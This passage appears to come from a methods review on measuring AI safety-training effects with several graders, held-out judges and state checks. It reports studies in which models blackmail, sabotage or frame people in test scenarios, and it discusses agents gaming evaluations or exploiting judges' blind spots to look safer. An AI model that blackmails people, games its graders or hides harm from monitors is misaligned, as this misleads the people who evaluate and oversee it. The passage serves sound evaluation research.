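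In a larger audit of twelve OLMo checkpoints, the bigger differences were more consistent across graders. Haiku labelled final answers on two sets of requests, SORRY-Bench's own judge scored answers to that benchmark's requests, and the Llama Guard classifier graded safety. The developers had also trained the base model through two longer series of stages, called Instruct and Think. Every grader rated Instruct safer than Think at each of three matching stages, and rated all six of those checkpoints safer than the base model. The two series used different data and objectives, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

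| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench, Haiku | Fulfilled requests, SORRY-Bench's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 34.9% |
| Think, after preference training | 12.2% | 46.3% |
| RL-Zero-Mix | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| RL-Zero-General | 55.7% | 89.0% |

Haiku rates RL-Zero-Mix as less safe than the Think model's checkpoint after preference training, while SORRY-Bench's judge rates it as safer. Even when both graders show an effect in the same direction, its size can differ. From the base model to that Think checkpoint, the rate falls by 27 points under Haiku and by 9 under SORRY-Bench's judge. RL-Zero-General scores worse than the base model under both graders in this table, but better under GPT and Opus in the three-judge comparison.

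### A case where another judge agreed

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide contrary evidence in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, where they trained a Qwen model to play a dementia caregiver in conversations with a simulated patient. Their method, T²-GRPO, rewards the caregiver model when the patient becomes less distressed or less resistant, and a larger Qwen model judges each conversation. If the judge finds a safety violation, such as the caregiver allowing the patient to do something dangerous, the whole conversation receives a penalty that no other reward can offset.

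Claude Opus 4.7, which had no part in the training, scored both models on the final test. The violation rate was 22.4% for the untrained model and 2.1% for the trained agent. This drop of about 20 points is good evidence that the improvement doesn't appear only when the training judge does the scoring.

Song and colleagues also asked whether the agent had learned to score well only with Qwen models. They had the training judge and DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from another developer, score 2,000 conversations from the trained agent. The safety verdicts differed in only 47 conversations, for a kappa of 0.87. By the earlier bound, replacing one judge with the other could change the trained agent's violation rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. Most of the differences were over whether the caregiver was being firm or coercive.

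This check covers only the trained agent, so the judges' disagreement on the untrained one is unknown. Both judges also followed the same instructions. With so few disagreements, a kappa of 0.87 is possible only if the two judges flagged roughly 10% of the conversations, about five times the rate Claude found in the main test. The conversations were different, but the two sets of scenarios came from the same source. Claude may be more lenient, in which case the direction of the improvement is more certain than the remaining 2.1% harm rate.

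### What a held-out grader can rule out

A held-out grader can reveal a gain that depends on the training judge's quirks. If a model has learned a phrase that makes only the training judge rate its actions as safer, another judge will still flag the harm, and the apparent improvement will shrink or disappear. Plaut crossed the two judges in the ToolEmu experiment for this reason. But the comparison alone doesn't show which judge is right when they disagree, and both may make the same mistake.

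Safety judges share mistakes. In a test against human labels before any training, Jev confidently missed 30 of 267 harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, but only 14 (6%) of the other 237. If the two judges' errors were independent, they would have had about three misses in common.

Those rates make it possible to work out how training against Jev could affect Llama Guard as a held-out grader. Suppose that training leaves the true unsafe rate at 20% but shifts the mix of harm, so that half of it now lies in Jev's blind spot instead of 11%. Llama Guard's miss rate would rise from 11% to 28%, although nobody had trained against it. Ignoring false alarms, the two judges would report:

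| Judge | Before | After | False improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (training judge) | 17.8% | 10.0% | 7.8 points |
| Llama Guard 3 (held out) | 17.8% | 14.4% | 3.4 points |

The held-out grader removes more than half, but not all, of the false improvement. The shift in this example is large, but the share of missed harm rose even more in the first WildGuard run. Adding more graders of the same kind, or using stronger ones, may not help much. The human audit found ten responses that Jev had confidently passed but whose final label was harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. This is a small sample, and the annotators themselves disagreed about such cases.

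For agents, a state check may be a better held-out grader than a second transcript judge, because it does not depend on the agent's prose. But the agent may have learned to cause harm that the judge misses and the check's author did not anticipate.

### A new grader and a new test

Re-grading tests whether the agent really behaved better in the stored runs. Because every grader scores the same runs, testing whether the agent would behave better in other situations requires new tasks.

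*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Anthropic that improved a model's results on one test but not on a separate set of audits. The test put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, using a judge model to filter out the rest.

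This first version only reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right action. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked even less well, probably because its scores were a poor guide to good behaviour in these situations. The researchers then generated responses with more explicit ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3%. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's separate automated audits.

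A different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, did better. The user faces the dilemma, so the model has no tools to use and nothing to gain. Training on 3 million tokens of this data (a token is a word or part of a word) matched the gains on the original test that had taken about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also scored best on overall misbehaviour in an older version of the separate assessment.

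A second judge would probably not have revealed the difference between these datasets, because blackmail is fairly easy to recognise in a transcript and the model trained on test-like scenarios really had become less likely to commit it in such scenarios. The measured effect was accurate for those tasks but did not reliably predict the model's behaviour on others.

Latif and colleagues also report a smaller example in which the judge stayed the same but the conditions changed. They trained VibeThinker with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and the model earned a higher average reward during training (0.86) than it did with either version of evolution strategies (0.78 and 0.79). The final test used new requests and left out the safety instructions that the model had received in training. On that test, the GRPO-trained model's unsafe rate was 15.2%, almost the same as the original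 model's 15.4%. The methods used different training prompts, so their average rewards are not strictly comparable, but GRPO's high reward did not carry over to the test.

A conflicting result is harder to interpret when the tasks and the grader change together. After training against WildGuard, Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to 4.0% and 6.3% in the two runs. But on StrongREJECT, which has its own harmful requests and grader, the average harm score rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031.

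## How to report a training effect under several graders

### Present practice

Most agent safety benchmarks come with a single way of scoring. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 use coded rules, 7 use a language model judge, 4 combine the two and 1 uses rubrics written by people. Li and colleagues describe judge models as the dominant approach, although coded rules are more common in their own count.

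They propose that papers on future benchmarks report at least eight things:

- the threat model and how much authority the agent has
- how realistic the environment is
- a metric that joins safety and usefulness
- how often the agent refuses harmless tasks
- harm scores weighted by severity
- variation across repeated runs, with 95% confidence intervals
- how the researchers audited the judge, if they used one
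- how closely the scores track general capability tests

None of the items requires a second grader. The judge audit comes closest, but if it pools all the runs, a judge can pass even when its errors changed with training, as in the earlier false-gain example.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) offers a general checklist for agent benchmarks, based on its authors' experience, good practice elsewhere, faults in existing benchmarks and field-specific advice. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, applies the checklist's three parts: task validity, outcome validity and benchmark reporting. A separate agent computes each score with the benchmark's standard code, never with code the tested agent wrote. Another agent, which the researchers validated against human judgement, inspects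 every trajectory for attempts to game the evaluation. These precautions make a single score more trustworthy, but measuring a training effect also requires the grader to make the same errors before and after training.

Some papers already add a second judge. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save procedures from past tasks and reuse them. An unsafe procedure saved in one task can cause harm in a later, harmless one. Their filter, SafeEvolve, checks procedures when the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them, without retraining the model. It cut harm in later tasks from 21.3% (16 of 75 tasks) to 4.0% (3 of 75).

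Mao and colleagues report their metrics under their original judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, and again under Grok 4.5, which comes from a third developer. Three people also labelled 450 trajectories without seeing the method names or the judges' verdicts. Grok matched the human majority on 93.56% of them, about as often as two of the people matched each other (93.78%).

If Grok disagreed with people at that rate both with and without the filter, the measured effect could shift by up to 13 points under the bound on differences, so a 17-point drop would still be a drop. But the pooled agreement rate does not show whether Grok was equally accurate in both conditions.

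### Choosing the grader before seeing the results

Researchers who use several graders have several chances to find a favourable result. If training has no effect, a 95% interval will wrongly show an improvement about 2.5% of the time under one grader. With three graders, the chance that at least one wrongly shows an improvement can reach 7.5%. Zhang tried 12 versions of a judge's prompt, and with that many the chance can reach 30%. The real figures would usually be lower, because graders that score the same runs tend to err together.

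Clinical researchers deal with this problem by naming a primary outcome before they collect data. Researchers who train agents can likewise name in advance the grader that will supply the headline effect, then report the results from the other graders whatever they show. The same advance statement should include any rule for combining graders.

Han and Takahashi (2026) show in *Safety Direction Adapter* how much a measured effect can depend on the scoring rule. They built a small weight patch to restore refusals in chat models that other people had fine-tuned, and used three judge models to label each answer. Before choosing how to combine the labels, they computed the patch's effect under five rules. On the smallest Llama models, the safety score rose by 8.5 points under majority vote, by 26.6 when one favourable vote was enough, and by 1.2 under keyword rules that didn't use the judges'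 labels.

The researchers chose the majority-vote rule after seeing the measured effects. They objected that the single-vote rule inflated the gains and that the keyword rule "does not improve the narrative". The majority-vote rule is defensible, and they published results under all five rules, but readers can't tell how much seeing the effects influenced the choice.

Naming a judge in advance also means fixing its version and its prompt. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, compared three models as judges of conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. They gave all three the same frozen prompt and verified it with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Fixing the model version was harder, because a limit of about 8.5 requests a minute made their planned preview version of Google's Flash model impractical. They switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash before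 collecting any data.

Switching judges halfway through a training experiment would do more damage, because the difference between the two judges would become part of the measured effect. Scoring both arms together, in random order, prevents this.

The language of a grader's instructions can change its verdict. In *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026), a Korean safety benchmark for chat models that read images, the judge marked the same answer about manipulating photos with AI unsafe when its instructions were in English and safe when they were in Korean.

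### What to store and what to label

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail scores are not enough. Shortcuts and faults in a benchmark can raise or lower a score, a good score may not predict usefulness in practice, and a capability score can hide dangerous actions. They want researchers to analyse the full log of each run, which should include what the grader received, its scoring instructions and its decision.

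With such a log, anyone can re-grade the runs later. Shaw could not do this with the older prompt-injection benchmark. Running a new state check also requires a copy of the final environment, because a transcript does not preserve the disk's contents.

Logs also record why a run ended. Kirgis and colleagues describe how an agent may decide to stop or may reach a limit on steps, time or cost. This information shows when a trained agent looks safer only because it reached a limit. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) treats this kind of inspection as quality control, a check on whether the evaluation worked as intended.

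People need to label runs from both the untrained and the trained agent, as Fiedler's advice to report Youden's J for each model implies. Many human checks pool results across models instead. Kim and colleagues, for example, had people label 300 answers and found 81.3% agreement with their automatic verdicts, but this overall figure can't show whether errors favoured one model over another. The labellers should not know which agent produced a run or how the judges scored it. Mao and colleagues took a similar precaution by hiding method names and verdicts.

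Results tables should give inaction and missing verdicts their own columns. Bounite and Iklassov recommend this for broken runs, and Kim and colleagues print a refusal rate beside each attack success rate. On their questions about specifically Korean risks, attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time against HyperCLOVA X THINK, which refused 51.0% of requests, and 43.0% of the time against A.X-4.0-VL-Light, which refused 2.0%. For an agent, the equivalent figures are the share of runs with no tool call and the share of harmless tasks completed, both measured before and after training.

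### A worked example

Suppose researchers run an agent once on each of 400 tasks, train it for safety, and run it on the same tasks again. They have named judge A as the primary grader. Judge B is a model from another developer that follows the same instructions, and a state check tests for completed harm. The figures are invented.

| Grader | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Training effect in points (95% interval) | No verdict, before → after |
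|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (primary) | 140 (35%) | 80 (20%) | 15.0 (9.8 to 20.2) | 0 → 0 |
| Judge B | 120 (30%) | 96 (24%) | 6.0 (1.2 to 10.8) | 0 → 0 |
| State check | 80 (20%) | 52 (13%) | 7.0 (3.0 to 11.0) | 4 → 16 |

The intervals are paired, meaning that they use the change on each task. Let b be the number of tasks that a grader marks unsafe only before training, and c the number it marks unsafe only afterwards. With n tasks,

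effect = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

and the 95% interval is the effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For judge A, b is 90 and c is 30, so the standard error is 2.6 points.

The difference between two graders' effects needs an interval too. Judges A and B disagree on 44 runs before training and 40 after, and their effects differ by 9.0 points. If no task produced a disagreement in both arms, the paired interval for that difference is 4.6 to 13.4 points. The two judges' separate intervals overlap slightly, but this does not mean they measured the same effect.

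These results support the sentence "Training lowered the unsafe rate by 15 points under the primary judge, and by 6 or 7 points under the other two graders." The sentence "Training cut unsafe behaviour by 43%" is true only under judge A. The reduction is 35% under the state check and 20% under judge B.

The state check could not read the environment in 4 runs before training and 16 after, and the table counts those runs as safe. The training effect it measures could be from 3 to 8 points, depending on what happened in those runs, before allowing for chance. Suppose also that the agent made no tool call in 20 runs before training and 48 after. Excluding those runs lowers the state check's measured effect from 7.0 points to 6.3, so little of the effect comes from the agent being inactive more often after training.

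Suppose that people label 100 random runs from each arm and mark 40 unsafe before training and 30 after. Judge A flags 32 of the 40 and 18 of the 30, while judge B flags 28 and 21. Judge A's sensitivity appears to have fallen from 80% to 60%, and judge B's stayed at 70%. Such a drop would inflate judge A's measured effect, but with so few unsafe runs it could be due to chance. The researchers should report the drop beside the headline figure and should not replace that figure with judge B's.

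Other results would support other sentences. In the next table, a positive number means that the agent became safer.

| State check | Judge A | Judge B | Sentence the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (3 to 11) | 8 (3 to 13) | 9 (4 to 14) | The unsafe rate fell by 7 to 9 points under all three graders. |
| 1 (−3 to 5) | 15 (10 to 20) | 14 (9 to 19) | Both judges recorded fewer unsafe runs, but completed harm did not clearly change. |
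| −6 (−10 to −2) | 15 (10 to 20) | 14 (9 to 19) | Completed harm rose, although both judges recorded fewer unsafe runs. |
| 7 (3 to 11) | 15 (10 to 20) | −6 (−11 to −1) | Completed harm fell, but the judges disagree about whether the agent behaved more safely overall. |

When both judges show a gain and the state check shows none, the trained agent may have stopped making attempts that would have failed anyway, or it may only describe its actions better. The three effects alone don't show which explanation is right, but people who read some of the runs can often tell.

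### When graders measure different things

Graders can disagree without either being wrong. Kim and colleagues used two judges, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B, and give two examples of conflicting verdicts. One answer listed psychological techniques powerful people could use to sway the public. GPT-5 nano marked it unsafe because it gave methods someone could copy, but Qwen passed it as an educational explanation. Another answer mocked protesting delivery workers. GPT-5 nano passed it because it contained no instructions for causing harm, but Qwen marked it unsafe because it was demeaning. The two judges seem to define harm differently.

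If graders measure different outcomes, the report should name each effect after its outcome. "Completed harm fell by 7 points" and "attempted or completed harm fell by 15 points" can both be true. The WASP results for Meta-SecAlign, for example, list diverted agents and completed attacks separately.

But researchers could use this argument to excuse any unwelcome result. One way to test it is to have people apply each grader's written definition to the same runs. If people who follow judge A's instructions reach judge A's verdicts, its disagreement with the state check comes from the definitions. If they reach other verdicts, judge A is making errors. Judges A and B in the worked example have the same instructions, so their disagreement can come from different definitions only if those instructions don't settle the disputed cases.

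### Majority votes and averages

Merging several graders' verdicts into one may not make the result more reliable. Han and Takahashi's three judges labelled 275,966 answers and agreed unanimously on only 22.4%. Three judges choosing between the same two labels by coin flip would have agreed unanimously 25% of the time. The judges were fairly small models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and stronger ones might agree more often.

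Han and Takahashi also calculated their patch's effect on the safety score from each judge's labels alone, using the same stored answers:

| Patched models | Majority | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge | Unanimous answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B | +1.3 | +0.3 | −3.8 | +2.5 | +2.7 |
| Based on Qwen 3.5 27B | +5.6 | +1.2 | +7.0 | +4.3 | −0.7 |

They conclude that no single judge can stand in for the majority, and they treat their effect sizes as only a rough guide. Keeping only the answers on which all judges agree removes most of the data and reverses the result for the Qwen-based models. They had no human labels, so nobody can tell which column is most accurate.

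A majority vote can show an effect that appears in none of the individual judges' results. Suppose that three judges each flag 30 of 100 runs both before and after training. Before training they all flag the same 30, so the majority's unsafe rate is 30%. After training their sets of 30 don't overlap, so no run gets two votes and the majority's rate falls to zero, although each judge's own rate is still 30%. Anyone who reports a majority effect should therefore report the individual effects beside it.

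Averaging the judges' unsafe rates avoids that problem, because the effect is then the average of the effects measured by each judge. But one outlying judge can skew the average. In Keeman and Keeman's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8% of the relevant messages as failures of crisis handling, while Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 9.7%. Gemini also scored messages from its own model family about one point higher on a five-point scale than the other judges did. Keeman and Keeman argue that averaging works when judges' errors are independent and cancel out, but that with equal weights, an outlier's leniency biases the result.

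If training halved the failures each judge marks, the effect would be 15.4 points under Claude, 4.9 under Gemini and about 10 under their average. Whether Gemini deserves less weight is a separate question. Keeman and Keeman's evidence on this comes from 173 messages scored by one psychologist, who helped design the test, and their paper promotes their own judge.

Taking the median of several judges' scores reduces the influence of an outlier, but it doesn't correct an error that most of the judges share. ODCV-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared, takes the median severity score from four judges and leaves out any judge from the tested model's own family. A ranking therefore compares models scored by different panels. A training experiment avoids this complication because the untrained and trained agents belong to the same family and get the same panel.

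Kim and colleagues scored 12 models with two judges, GPT-5 nano and Qwen, under four rules: either judge flags the answer, both do, GPT-5 nano alone decides, or Qwen alone decides. On the Korean-specific questions, the average attack success rate was 30.9% under the either-judge rule and 13.8% when both judges had to agree. The order of the models hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.95 against the either-judge rule. They conclude that the rule affects the scale of the rates but not the models' safety ranking.

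The same models came out at the top and bottom under all four rules, which is good evidence about those positions. The evidence is weaker for the models in between. On the benchmark's general questions, the correlation fell to 0.69 under two of the rules, so roughly a quarter of all pairs of models changed order.

An unchanged order also says little about the size of an effect. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues scored seven of the models on the Korean-specific questions with Qwen alone. All seven kept the order they had under the either-judge rule, but the gaps changed:

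| Models compared | Gap, either judge | Gap, Qwen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B and 8B | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Phi-4 and Qwen3-VL 30B | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| Phi-4 and Ministral-3 14B | 0.1 | 5.3 |

A training effect is a gap of this kind, so changing the grading rule could shrink it by two-thirds, or widen it from almost zero to 5 points, without changing the ranking.

### What the extra graders cost

Adding a second judge requires no new agent runs. In the worked example, the judge would read 800 stored trajectories, which would take about an hour and a half even at the 8.5 requests a minute that Keeman and Keeman found too slow. A grader that investigates the environment would take longer. Setia and colleagues' state reader averaged 24 tool calls a run on OS-Harm. At that average, grading all 800 runs at the same request rate would take about 38 hours if each call needed one request.

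A state check is cheap to run but takes effort to write, because someone has to anticipate the harms in each task. Li and colleagues describe such checks as reliable but hard to extend to new kinds of risk. Human labels are usually the largest expense. Collecting three labels for each of Mao and colleagues' 450 trajectories requires 1,350 readings.

Researchers with a small labelling budget can start with the runs on which the judges disagree. The worked example has 84 of these, and they account for the whole 9-point difference between judges A and B. Labelling them would show which judge was right more often in each arm. To find mistakes that both judges made, researchers also need to label a random sample of the runs on which the judges agree, drawn from both arms.

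A team that can use only one grader can still publish a useful result by naming the grader in the claim, as in "unsafe runs fell by 15 points under judge A". If the team also releases the trajectories from both arms, someone else can score them with a second grader later.
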